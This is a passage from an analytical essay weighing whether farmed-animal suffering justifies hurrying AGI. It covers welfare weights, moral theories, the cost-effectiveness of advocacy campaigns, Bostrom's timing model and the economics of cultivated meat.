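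If we weight the animals by neuron count instead, the total for meat chickens falls from 830 million DALYs to 6.4 million, about 130 times less. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's has about 220 million, or 0.26% as many. If a shrimp has around 100,000 neurons, a figure often given for lobsters, all the world's farmed shrimp come to about 67,000 DALYs. Their total drops from twice the chickens' total to about 1% of it.

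This difference matters a great deal for the timing of AGI. If an extra year of farming causes 830 million DALYs in chickens alone, it is a disaster on the scale of the worst human ones. If the figure is 6.4 million, the harm is still serious, but a modest improvement in human health could outweigh it.

Counting neurons is simple and gives the answer that many people expect, but Rethink Priorities is sceptical of it as a measure of welfare. Neurons do many jobs that have nothing to do with feeling, and nobody thinks that a person with a larger brain suffers more from a burn. Rethink Priorities still gave the neuron model some weight, as a compromise with people who favour it. That seems reasonable, since nobody can check which model is right.

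### How much weight does an animal's suffering deserve?

The calculation above assumes that a unit of suffering is equally bad in a chicken and in a human. Peter Singer defended this principle, which he calls equal consideration of interests, in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argues that a pig has an interest in avoiding pain, and that ignoring this interest because the pig isn't human is a prejudice like racism. He doesn't claim that animals and humans should get the same treatment, since a pig has no interest in voting, or that their lives are equally valuable. As a utilitarian, Singer also thinks that suffering adds up across individuals. Given how many animals are farmed, his view implies that factory farming is one of the most important problems in the world, unless the animals' welfare ranges are tiny.

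Tom Regan opposed farming more strongly, and for different reasons. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that any animal with beliefs, desires and a welfare of its own has inherent value, and that nobody may treat it as a mere resource. Farming treats animals that way, so Regan wanted commercial animal farming abolished and would not have settled for bigger cages. He was most confident that this reasoning applies to mammals. It is much harder to extend to shrimp, which may have no beliefs or desires.

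Regan also rejected adding up harms across individuals. In his best-known example, four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four. He thought the dog should go overboard, because death would deprive it of less than it would any of the people. He thought the same would be true of a million dogs, because no single dog would lose as much as a person would, and no one suffers the dogs' combined loss. For Regan, factory farming is a grave injustice that people must end, but the figure of 830 million DALYs doesn't measure how grave it is. Someone who shares his view can call factory farming a priority and still refuse to weigh the total suffering it causes against the lives that might be lost if AGI arrives early or late.

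Shelly Kagan also adds up welfare across individuals, but he doesn't count everyone's equally. In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), he argues that moral status comes in degrees, and that beings with more developed mental capacities have a stronger claim even when the same amount of welfare is at stake. If a chicken's suffering deserved a tenth of the weight of equal human suffering, the chickens' total would fall from 830 million to 83 million DALYs a year, which is still hard to dismiss for one species. Kagan gives no such figure, but he regards the way people treat animals as a moral horror.

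Rethink Priorities calls this kind of hierarchy "very hard to defend". One difficulty is that a chicken's simpler mind seems to count against it twice, first as a reason for giving it a lower welfare range and then as a reason for discounting whatever welfare remains. Defenders can coherently reply that how much a being feels and how much its feelings matter are separate questions, but they still have to explain why a capacity for planning or self-awareness should make a toothache matter more.

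Other philosophers give animals no direct weight. Immanuel Kant held that people owe duties only to rational beings, and that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people crueller to one another. Peter Carruthers argued in *The Animals Issue* (1992) that morality consists of the rules rational agents would agree to, and that animals take no part in such agreements. On these views, factory farming is a problem only to the extent that it harms people, for instance by breeding resistant bacteria or pandemic viruses. The usual objection is that babies and people with severe mental disabilities can't make agreements either, and almost everyone thinks their pain matters in itself. Carruthers replied that rational agents would choose rules protecting all humans, to keep society stable and avoid slippery slopes. But this makes a baby's protection depend on how adults would react if babies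 had none, which seems to be the wrong reason for protecting them.

A reader who is unsure which of these views is right can average them, weighting each by how likely they think it is. Someone who gave Singer's view a 10% chance, and the view that animals don't count a 90% chance, would still get 83 million DALYs. Critics of this method complain that the theory with the biggest numbers always determines the result. Regan's view is also hard to include, because it gives no total to average.

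### What a dollar can do

A large problem is a poor priority if money can't reduce it. Bollard says that all work against factory farming worldwide receives less than $300 million a year, and that less than $200 million of this supports approaches with good evidence. The total is about a third of a cent for each land animal killed. He says that philanthropists spend 50 times as much on climate advocacy alone, and that cat and dog shelters and rescue groups in the United States spend 25 times as much.

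Much of the best-known work is corporate campaigns, in which advocates press supermarkets and restaurants to stop buying from the worst farms. The share of hens kept outside cages has risen from under 10% to 47% in the United States and has reached 62% in the European Union. Bollard says the campaigns now keep over 200 million hens out of cages and improve the lives of more than a billion meat chickens each year.

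The headline claim of Patel's interview is that $1 averts ten years of animal suffering. Bollard himself said, more cautiously, that a year of *improved* life costs far less than ten cents. This was a rough spoken estimate, based on campaign spending of less than $100 million a year "over a couple of years" and his belief that the campaigners brought reform forward by years or decades.

By his figures, the claim depends on how much the campaigns cost and how many years they brought reform forward. A billion meat chickens living seven weeks each make about 135 million years of life. Adding the hens brings the total to 335 million animal-years for each year that reform came early. If the campaigns cost $200 million, each dollar bought 1.7 animal-years for each year gained, so reform would need to have come six years early to reach ten animal-years per dollar. If they cost $100 million a year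 for five years, it would need to have come fifteen years early. Either is possible, but nobody can observe when companies would have acted without the pressure.

An earlier estimate was similar. In *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent* (2019), Saulius Šimčikas, then at Rethink Priorities, reached the range in his title by combining the number of birds covered by company pledges with guesses about how many companies would keep them. He too counted years affected rather than years of suffering removed, a distinction that matters because a hen in a crowded barn still suffers.

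Rethink Priorities illustrates how to convert such improvements into human terms. Suppose a caged hen's welfare is halfway down to her worst possible state and a barn hen's is a quarter of the way down. If a hen's welfare range is 10% of a human's, moving her from a cage to a barn for a year averts 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 DALYs. With the median welfare range of 0.332, it averts 0.083. At ten hen-years per dollar, averting one DALY would then cost about $1.20. The charity evaluator GiveWell has put the cost of saving a child's life through its best charities at around $5,000, or roughly $80 per DALY. On these figures, helping hens is the much cheaper way to avert a DALY. With the neuron weighting, the cost for hens rises to about $150 per DALY, and saving children becomes cheaper.

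The conversion also assumes that hens and humans can each suffer as much as they can enjoy themselves. If hens can instead suffer nine times as much as they can enjoy themselves, while the assumption still holds for humans, the same reform is worth nearly twice as much.

Critics of the campaigns raise problems that this arithmetic leaves out. Many companies that made pledges are now trying to drop or ignore them, as Bollard acknowledges, and some of any new funding would go toward enforcing those pledges. The legal scholar Gary Francione argues that reforms do harm by making people comfortable with eating animals. There is little evidence for this, and campaigns that raise the price of eggs might equally lead people to buy fewer. The first campaigns probably went after the most willing companies, so past averages overstate what the next dollar would achieve. Bollard also directed the largest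 funder in the field, so he knows the work unusually well and has an obvious interest in its success.

Even a much worse ratio would matter to the debate about AGI. At ten animal-years per dollar, $1 billion would improve as many years of life as all the world's meat chickens live in a year. If reform halves their suffering, as in the hen example, $2 billion would offset those chickens' suffering during one extra year of waiting for AGI. Bollard doubts that the ratio would hold at that scale, because he thinks such opportunities exist only when few people fund them. But at a tenth of his ratio, the cost would be $20 billion, still a small part of the hundreds of billions that companies spend each year on building AI.

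## Why might animal suffering be a reason to hurry AGI?

Delaying a very beneficial technology means losing the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to estimate this loss for the largest case he could think of, the settlement of space. People who want AGI sooner for the sake of farmed animals make the same kind of argument on a smaller scale.

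### The price of waiting

Bostrom began with the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could use each star to power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. That would be enough to simulate 10³⁸ people at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or very roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind, he also estimated the loss if ordinary humans lived around those stars, and got more than ten trillion lives a second.

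Bostrom advised utilitarians to put safety first and to care about speed only where it doesn't conflict with safety, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically hasten or delay space settlement by only years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Later writers mostly cite the essay for his case for safety. According to a reference entry titled *Astronomical waste*, they often use the phrase for what humanity would lose by going extinct, although Bostrom meant the cost of delay.

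Bostrom's conclusion depends on the idea that it is good to create happy people who would otherwise never exist. Many people reject this. On a "person-affecting" view, what matters is how things go for people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, and nobody is harmed by never being born. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill everyone alive, but the trillions of missing descendants would not add to the loss. Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who hold this view should care much more about speed, because those alive today can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die.

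### Bostrom's model for people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) turns that remark into a model. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

In the simplest version, people can launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is x, launching raises life expectancy when

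(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Life expectancy rises for any x below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. The formula covers only life expectancy, and most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

The more useful version lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. If d is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk, and t is the number of years people wait, then

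expected years of life = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − d × e^(−rt)) × 1,400

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the share of people still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years they would then gain. Waiting improves the odds of a good launch, but fewer people live to see it.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best wait is then 9.4 years. By that time the risk has fallen to about 19%, and about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died. Life expectancy comes to about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best wait for many other combinations, including these:

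| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the risk starts high and safety work reduces it at a moderate rate. If safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting is pointless, and if it reduces the risk very fast, a short wait is enough. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly safety progress, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops to zero.

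Bostrom's last refinement, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", separates building AGI from releasing it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk is 20%, and safety work removes 10% of that risk each year until AGI arrives. If people could choose the timing, the best plan in the model would be to build AGI immediately, test it for 1.3 years and then release it, 3.7 years before it would otherwise have arrived.

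The mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's model ignores what people want, which often includes humanity surviving after their own deaths. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A commenter under the forum version argues that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Replying to a different commenter, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view.

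The model also overstates how many people would die during a delay. It sets everyone's chance of dying each year at one in forty, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide. The real figure is about 62 million, because much of the world's population is young. With a more realistic death rate, the model would estimate less harm from waiting.

### Adding farmed animals

Bostrom briefly mentions animal suffering as one of the harms of going without superintelligence, but his model counts only years of human life. Adding farmed animals strengthens the case for speed, though by less than one might expect.

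If we use the median welfare ranges and the same invented figure for how badly the animals fare, meat chickens lose about 830 million DALYs a year, and pigs, fish and shrimp bring the total to between 6 and 8 billion. Suppose we add these losses to Bostrom's formula and assume they stop on the day of the launch, whether it goes well or kills everyone. With a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, the best wait without animals is 9.4 years. Counting chickens shortens it by about two weeks, and counting all these animals shortens it by three or four months.

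The effect is small because Bostrom considers a case in which AGI greatly extends human life. Even at the real death rate, if the 62 million people who die during each year of delay each missed 1,400 years of life, they would lose about 87 billion years, more than ten times the animals' total. If AGI only raised the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 60, which Bostrom also considers, the same 62 million people would lose less than 4 billion years, and the animals' total would be larger. Animal suffering therefore matters most to the timing of AGI for someone who expects AGI to end farming but doubts that it will greatly extend human life.

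Hurrying AGI would also do little for the meat chickens alive today, because they live so briefly that almost all of them would be dead even if AGI arrived in a year. The gain would come from billions of later chickens never hatching. On a strict person-affecting view, this helps no one, because no particular chicken's life goes better. Bostrom said in 2003 that, on this view, effects on *which* people come to exist give no general moral reason to act.

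Many people think it is wrong to create a being whose life will be miserable, even though nobody has a duty to create happy ones. If farmed chickens' lives contain more bad than good, preventing those lives is a real benefit, and delay does real harm. But anyone who counts the suffering of chickens that will hatch next year has no obvious reason to ignore animals that might suffer in a thousand years. Browning and Veit (2022) complain that nearly all academic work on longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, discusses only humans. *Longtermism and animals* argues that animals are so numerous that their welfare could outweigh ours in any long-run calculation.

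Once those later animals count, Bostrom's older reasoning applies to them too. Slightly improving the chance that AGI treats animals well for millions of years could matter far more than ending farming a few years sooner. Bostrom's 2026 model favours speed largely because it leaves out the far future, and an argument based on animals who don't exist yet can't easily do the same. Defenders of hurrying could reply that nobody can predict or influence what happens to animals in the far future, so only the next few decades should guide us. That is a reasonable but additional assumption, and their argument depends heavily on it.

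The surgery comparison also fits animals badly. A patient who has a dangerous operation takes the risk for her own benefit, but hurrying AGI for the sake of chickens exposes 8 billion people to a risk of death without asking them, mostly for the benefit of others. People who think that animals and humans count equally might accept this, but imposing that risk needs a stronger defence than Bostrom's.

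### Is the case for delay really utilitarian?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI for effective altruists, defends speed differently. He argues that the standard case for delaying AI only appears to be utilitarian. That case combines Bostrom's idea that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed with the claim that a delay would reduce the risk from AI.

Barnett thinks the first step works for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid could destroy civilisation and leave nothing in its place. AIs that killed or overpowered humanity might go on to build a civilisation, and if they had experiences or preferences, a utilitarian would have to count their welfare too. Such a takeover would be terrible for the people who died, but the long future would not be empty. Barnett concludes that people who regard this outcome as the loss of nearly everything valuable are giving special weight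 to the human species, which utilitarianism doesn't allow.

He argues that this leaves a trade-off for people alive now. He supposes that AI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. If AI-driven medicine would save about 68 million people a year, the pause would lead to the deaths of 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, while reducing everyone's risk of death by one percentage point. He accepts that delay would be sensible for someone who thinks the risk is very high.

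One critic replied that Barnett had no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, and that he couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling doubters speciesist. Barnett answered that such a civilisation might be worth more than ours or less. Another critic pointed out that people share genes and culture with their descendants, and so are likely to share many values with them, but have no comparable connection to AIs. The first critic agreed that a pause would not be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and future lives had no value, but he expected a larger reduction.

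The critics are right that Barnett hasn't shown that a world run by AIs would be about as good as one run by humans. He says his claim is narrower, and that a utilitarian could still favour delay if AIs turned out not to be conscious, or if misaligned AI would cause immense suffering. If species doesn't matter, farmed animals count too, and Barnett's example understates the harm of a pause because it includes only human deaths. But a utilitarian would then also have to consider how the AIs that replaced us would treat animals, which Barnett's argument doesn't cover.

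### What a year of delay costs

The cost to farmed animals is easy to calculate once someone has guessed how likely AGI is to end farming. Call this probability p. In 2024 people slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals, so at the current rate

expected cost of one year's delay = p × 87.9 billion animals

| Chance that AGI ends farming (p) | Land animals per year of delay | Land animals per day of delay | Meat chickens' suffering per year of delay |
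|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.8 billion | 24 million | 83 million DALYs |
| 0.5 | 44 billion | 120 million | 415 million DALYs |
| 0.9 | 79 billion | 217 million | 747 million DALYs |

The two individual guesses about cultivated meat, 56% and 32%, give 49 billion and 28 billion animals a year. Including farmed fish would more than double any of these figures. The neuron weighting, however, lowers the estimate of the chickens' suffering at p = 0.5 from 415 million DALYs to about 3 million.

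The strongest point in the argument for hurrying is that even the lowest figure in the table is very large. If AGI had a 10% chance of ending animal farming, a year's delay would mean nearly 9 billion more farmed animals on average.

A year's delay adds a year to the end of factory farming, so the formula should use the toll for that last year. If slaughter kept growing by 1.85% annually and factory farming would otherwise end in ten years, about 106 billion land animals would be slaughtered in the extra year.

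It also assumes that farming would end a year later if AGI came a year later. The length of the gap between AGI and the end of farming doesn't matter, as long as it is the same whenever AGI arrives. But if the end of farming depends partly on things whose timing is independent of AGI, such as food regulation or a generation of meat-eaters growing old, then delaying AGI by a year might delay the end of farming by only six months, which would halve every figure in the table.

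Most importantly, p, the probability that AGI ends factory farming, should include only the cases in which farming would have continued without AGI. If AGI has a 50% chance of ending factory farming, but something else would have ended it first in two-fifths of those cases, p is 0.3. A year of delay would then mean an expected 26 billion more farmed animals, rather than the 44 billion the simple formula gives.

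The formula assumes that nothing changes for animals in the remaining cases, where AGI doesn't end farming. A commenter on Bostrom's paper objects that he similarly overlooks outcomes for people that are much worse than everyone dying, such as AI trapping large numbers of them in permanent servitude. Another, who expects the powerful to neglect or abuse the powerless, asks, "How's veganism doing?" If AGI could multiply animal suffering, hurrying it could do harm that the formula leaves out.

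### Should anyone try to hurry AGI?

Even if p is high and the outcome for animals would be no worse if AGI came early, it doesn't follow that animal advocates should spend money or effort on speeding it up.

No one person or policy can move the date of AGI much, but that alone doesn't defeat the case for hurrying, because a small share of an enormous benefit can still be large. At p = 0.5, bringing AGI forward by one minute would spare about 84,000 land animals. Whether hurrying is worthwhile depends on what else the same effort could do.

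If companies spend $500 billion a year on AI and progress is proportional to spending, which is a generous assumption, an extra $1 million would bring AGI forward by about a minute. With p at 0.5 and 10 billion meat chickens alive at any time, that minute is worth about 10,000 chicken-years on factory farms. At an estimated ten animal-years per dollar, spending the same $1 million on corporate campaigns would improve 10 million animal-years. Even if that estimate is ten times too high and each reform removes only half of an animal's suffering, the campaigns would do about fifty times as much good. They also help animals now and don't put anyone's life at risk.

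Governments have more influence over the date. Bostrom points out that restrictions on chip exports or taxes on data centres would probably slow AI, even though people propose or oppose them mainly for other reasons. If such a policy delayed AGI by three months, the expected toll at p = 0.5 would be about 11 billion land animals. An advocate deciding whether to support a pause should count that against it. But Bostrom warns that his models don't support any particular policy by themselves, because nobody fully controls the date and attempts to change it have side effects. Most of his examples are of pauses that backfire, for instance by pushing research into secret military programmes. Campaigns for speed could backfire too, for example by weakening safety rules that would have protected people and animals.

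If narrower AI tools could make alternative proteins good and cheap enough to end factory farming, they would be a more targeted way to do so than hurrying AGI. They could also weaken the case for hurrying, as Bostrom's analysis of medicine suggests. He finds that if a breakthrough against ageing came without AGI, it would be reasonable to wait much longer for AGI, because fewer people would die in the meantime. Just knowing that the breakthrough was coming would justify the longer wait. For example, if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait after that might lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years would today.

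If advocates and scientists could end most factory farming within 15 years without AGI, even a much longer delay to AGI would prolong that farming by at most 15 years. Spending money on alternative proteins or better farm conditions helps animals directly, and also reduces how much they would suffer while people wait for a safer AGI. Money spent on hurrying AGI helps them only if AGI ends factory farming and doesn't bring something worse.

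## Could advanced AI make cheap meat without animals?

The chance that AGI ends factory farming depends heavily on whether it leads to a substitute as cheap as meat from animals. Writers on AGI mostly discuss cultivated meat, which companies already make in small amounts. It is less clear how cheaply they could make it in large amounts, or how much of the remaining work greater intelligence would speed up.

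### How companies make it

A producer starts with a cell line, a stock of animal cells that keeps dividing outside the body. Most companies want cells that can float in liquid, because cells that must cling to a surface are harder to grow in bulk. Companies freeze samples in a cell bank and thaw some for each production run.

The cells grow in a liquid called the growth medium. It contains sugar, amino acids (the building blocks of protein), fats, salts and vitamins, and often growth factors, which are proteins that signal cells to divide. Workers move the growing culture through larger and larger bioreactors, steel tanks that keep the cells warm, stirred and supplied with oxygen. They then separate the cells from the liquid, which leaves a wet paste suitable for nuggets or mince. To make something like a steak, the producer must also grow the cells on an edible scaffold that gives them structure.

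*Scale‐up economics for cultured meat* (Humbird, 2021) explains why the tanks are hard to enlarge. In its model, animal cells divide about once a day, much more slowly than microbes. The cells give off ammonia and carbon dioxide, which slow growth as they build up. Stronger stirring and bubbling would clear the carbon dioxide but can burst the cells, which have no rigid wall.

Humbird simulated a 20,000-litre tank. With ordinary cells, ammonia stopped growth at 7 grams of cells per litre, which is far too dilute to be worth harvesting. Cells with a more efficient metabolism reached 110 grams per litre. In larger tanks, carbon dioxide lowered the achievable density again.

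### What sets the cost

The growth medium is usually the largest running cost of cultured meat. *MuSC cultivation for cultured meat production*, a scientific review, cites estimates that it makes up half or more of variable operating costs in some scenarios.

Bioreactors are expensive too, mainly because a single stray bacterium can ruin a batch. Humbird estimated that the vessel and stirrer of a 20,000-litre bioreactor would cost $330,000, but that the installed system, with sterile piping and controls, would cost $1.5 million. His allowances for engineering, construction and contingencies raise that to about $2.8 million. He counted 15% of this investment, or about $410,000, as a cost of each year's production.

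Suppose the tank is four-fifths full and yields one batch a week for 50 weeks a year, an invented schedule. At 110 grams per litre it produces

50 × 16,000 litres × 0.11 kg = 88,000 kg a year

The tank then adds about $4.70 to the cost of each kilogram, not counting medium, staff, smaller tanks or a building. At half the density it adds $9.40.

### What the cost studies found

The first cultivated burger, in 2013, reportedly cost $330,000, according to The Unjournal's *Workshop*. Researchers have since modelled the cost of production in a large factory, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions. *Preliminary Techno-Economic Assessment of Animal Cell-Based Meat*, a 2020 model from the University of California, Davis, estimates costs in four scenarios. They range from $437,000 a kilogram down to $1.95, according to *Cultured meat*, a comparison of such models.

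| Study | Cost per kg | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Humbird, 2021 | $37 or $51 | Efficient cells; purified amino acids; pharmaceutical-style tanks |
| CE Delft, 2021 | $149, falling to $6.43 | The low figure combines several optimistic changes |
| Pasitka and colleagues, 2024 | $13.75 to $22.27 | Chicken cells; medium at $0.63 a litre; continuous production |
| Arthur D. Little for Gourmey, 2025 | €7 | Six 5,000-litre tanks; medium at €0.20 a litre; no scaffold |
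| Arthur D. Little, 2026 | Low €40s now, about €10 by 2030 | Shared factories; much larger volumes |

The 2024 figures and CE Delft's $6.43 come from The Unjournal's *TEA Comparison*, which its publishers describe as largely AI-generated. It has at least one error, giving Humbird's yearly capital charge as about 20% instead of 15%. But *Entomoculture*, a journal article, confirms Humbird's two main results of $37 for tanks that workers fill and then empty, and $51 for perfusion, in which fresh medium flows through continuously while a filter keeps the cells in.

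Humbird concluded that cultivated meat would probably stay too expensive to displace much ordinary meat. According to Protein Report's *The Case for Cultured Meat Has Changed*, he thought growth medium could not realistically cost less than $1 a litre, so the meat would cost more than $16 a kilogram. Several companies now report paying $0.20 a litre or less. The Good Food Institute (GFI), a nonprofit that promotes alternative proteins, also objected that he had covered only some of the possible production methods, in its *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis*.

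CE Delft, a research consultancy, worked with GFI and used companies' private data, so outsiders can't reproduce its results. *Empirical economic analysis shows cost-effective continuous manufacturing of cultivated chicken* (Pasitka, Wissotsky and colleagues, 2024) based its estimate on experiments. It reported densities of up to 130 million cells per millilitre, which The Unjournal converts to about 430 grams per litre. Humbird had treated 258 grams per litre as the practical limit, because denser cultures become too thick to stir. But the team modelled the large factory and didn't build it, and the company behind the work has since failed.

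The €7 estimate deserves more doubt. Gourmey, a French company now called Parima, commissioned it, and GFI says the published version leaves out details needed to check it. According to SynBioBeta, a biotechnology news site, the six tanks would yield over 3 million pounds a year, or about 45 kilograms per litre of tank. GFI says Vow, an Australian company with the largest working plant, can make up to "low hundreds" of tons. Even at 300 tons, Vow would get only 9 to 15 kilograms per litre, depending on whether all its tanks are counted or just the largest.

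A year after endorsing the €7 figure, the same consultancy put the cost of a finished product in 2026 at just over €40. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one covered only production in a modelled factory. Still, the later figure is probably the better guide to what companies can do today.

### The industry in 2026

GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* counts 142 companies that specialise in cultivated meat, down from 155 a year earlier. They raised $73.9 million in 2025, compared with $139 million in 2024. Most operate tanks smaller than 1,000 litres, and only three kept products on sale throughout 2025.

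Believer Meats, the company behind Pasitka and colleagues' chicken study, built a factory in North Carolina designed to make more than 10,000 tons of meat a year. The company filed for bankruptcy a few weeks after the Department of Agriculture cleared the plant to operate. By then the plant had cost $154 million. The Dutch company Meatable announced its closure in December 2025, according to EntrepreneurLoop's *The Meatable Shutdown*.

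The technical news has been better. Green Queen's *Parima Validates Cost-Effective Commercial Cultivated Meat Production with Vow Partnership* reported in July 2026 that Parima had grown duck cells in Vow's 22,000-litre tank and harvested tonnes of them in a single run. Vow says its own largest harvest was 1,500 kilograms. That is about 70 grams per litre, within the industry range of 55 to 100 that Arthur D. Little reports. Humbird's price estimates for growth medium now look too high, but his limit of 110 grams per litre for large tanks has held so far.

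Vow has also shown that tanks can be cheaper than he assumed. It says its largest tank cost 80% less than a similar ready-made one. But GFI notes that nobody published a new peer-reviewed cost model in 2025, so outsiders still have little reliable information about what whole factories cost.

### How much would someone have to build?

According to one estimate, growing just 0.3% of the meat the world is projected to produce in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the bioreactor capacity of today's pharmaceutical industry. At the same productivity, growing all of it would take roughly 3,700 to 15,000 times that capacity. If each litre of bioreactor capacity produced ten times as much, it would still take hundreds of times what the industry has today.

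Humbird's estimates are similar. He considered an industry making 100,000 tonnes a year, equal to about 0.14% of the world's beef. At 88 tonnes per tank, it would need more than 1,100 tanks of 20,000 litres. At his prices the tanks would cost about $3.1 billion, nearly as much as the $3.4 billion that cultivated meat companies have raised since 2016. With Vow's savings they might cost well under $1 billion, but replacing the other 99.86% of beef would take far more tanks.

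### What AI does now

One use of AI is designing growth media. If a medium has 30 ingredients and each can be at a low, medium or high level, there are about 200 trillion possible recipes. Researchers can't test them all, so they try a few dozen, fit a statistical model to the results, and use it to choose which recipes to try next, narrowing the search with each round.

AI protein design could make growth factors cheaper by finding changes that might keep them working for longer in the warm culture medium, so that producers need less of them. Similar tools can help engineers choose which genes to change in the cells, or in the microbes that make ingredients for the medium. In Humbird's analysis, ordinary cells stopped growing at 7 grams per litre because they wasted nutrients and made too much ammonia, so metabolism is an obvious target.

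Companies also model how a process will behave in a bigger tank, where mixing is slower and gases are harder to control. GFI's report describes a partnership between Parima and DeepLife, an AI company, to improve recipes, protein yield and taste. DeepLife is building a "digital twin" of bird cells, a computer model that researchers can use to try changes before testing them on real cells.

These tools have too little training data because companies treat their cell lines, recipes and operating conditions as trade secrets. The field has no large shared datasets like those used to train the best AI models in biology. The Bezos Earth Fund, a philanthropy, has given two groups grants to build open AI tools for the field, which may help.

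Experiments are also slow. Growing one gram of cells into a full batch of 1.76 tonnes takes about 21 doublings, or three weeks at one a day. A researcher can run thousands of tiny cultures at once, but their results don't fully predict what will happen in a 20,000-litre tank.

### What AGI could add

An AGI could plan experiments, run them through robots, and learn from the results around the clock. It might need fewer experiments if it understood cells well enough to predict what a change would do. It could look for fast-growing cells that waste little, or work out how to feed them on broken-down soy protein instead of purified amino acids. According to The Unjournal, the change in feed alone lowers Humbird's cost estimate from $37 to about $22 a kilogram.

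Humbird thought that displacing ordinary meat would require both efficient cells and cheap plant-based media, and that even these together would not be enough. An AGI might overcome his other obstacles with a different kind of reactor, but cells still couldn't make more protein than the amino acids they receive, and in practice they make less, as *Environmental Impacts of Cultured Meat* points out.

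Someone would also have to use AGI to develop cultivated meat. If AGI is cheap and widely available, the companies and charities that care about cultivated meat can do this themselves. If a few firms or governments control AGI, cultivated meat will compete for access to it with medicine, defence and more profitable uses. AI already competes with cultivated meat for funding, and took nearly half of all private investment worldwide in 2025.

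Even with a perfect design, the industry would need steel, pumps, sensors, electricity, and people or robots to assemble the equipment. Vow's 300 tonnes would have to double about 18 times to match world beef production. That would take about 18 years if capacity doubled every year, or about nine if robots could double it every six months.

Production capacity need not double at a steady rate, because factories can be built with materials from the whole economy. A much richer world could build thousands of factories at once, and some commenters think a couple of years might be enough once the designs exist. That is plausible if AGI quickly leads to large numbers of capable robots. Without them, AGI would shorten the research much more than the construction.

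Some obstacles are commercial. Clément Santander of Arthur D. Little told FoodNavigator (*Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?*, 2026) that suppliers won't cut the price of growth medium until they have firm orders, while meat companies won't place large orders until the price falls. A government or a rich donor could end this deadlock today by guaranteeing to buy a certain amount. Even then, producers would need approvals and willing customers.

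### Why animals would get cheaper too

After AGI, cultivated meat would have to compete with animal farming that could be much cheaper than it is now. Robots that build and run bioreactors could also build and run barns. A better understanding of biology would help breeders produce animals that grow faster and get sick less often. Cheaper crops would lower costs for both industries, because cells and animals are both fed largely on products of maize and soy.

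If labour, buildings and energy became very cheap, feed would make up most of the remaining cost. Farmers measure how well animals use feed with the feed conversion ratio, the kilograms of feed an animal eats for each kilogram of weight it gains. The ratio is typically 6 or more for cattle fattened on grain, and less than 2 for chickens and shrimp. Cattle use much of their feed to keep warm, move about and grow bones. Cells grown in a tank don't need feed for most of these purposes.

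From Humbird's equation for efficient cells, a kilogram of wet cells takes about 0.36 kg of sugar and 0.27 kg of amino acids, or 0.63 kg in all. The total can be less than a kilogram because the cells are 70% water. But these are refined ingredients, which cost more per kilogram than animal feed. Cells are cheaper to feed than an animal as long as

price of cell feed ÷ price of animal feed < feed conversion ratio ÷ 0.63

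For cattle, the right-hand side is about 9.5, so cells would still be cheaper to feed even if the refined ingredients cost nine times as much as cattle feed. For shrimp, it is at most 3.2. Cultivated beef could therefore undercut conventional beef fairly easily, while cultivated shrimp might never undercut conventional shrimp. The comparison slightly favors animals because it counts weight that people don't eat, but it also leaves out the cost of the tanks used to grow cells.

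FoodNavigator gives European prices in February 2026 of €7.60 a kilogram for beef, €2.92 for chicken and €1.50 for pork. Arthur D. Little calls €10 a kilogram rough parity for cultivated meat, but that is more than three times the price of chicken. GFI has assumed that a kilogram of cells needs 8 to 13 litres of growth medium, which would cost €1.60 to €2.60 at €0.20 a litre. That is more than the price of pork, and a producer matching the price of chicken would have €0.32 to €1.32 a kilogram left for all other costs. Reusing medium would lower the cost, but the prices to match are very low.

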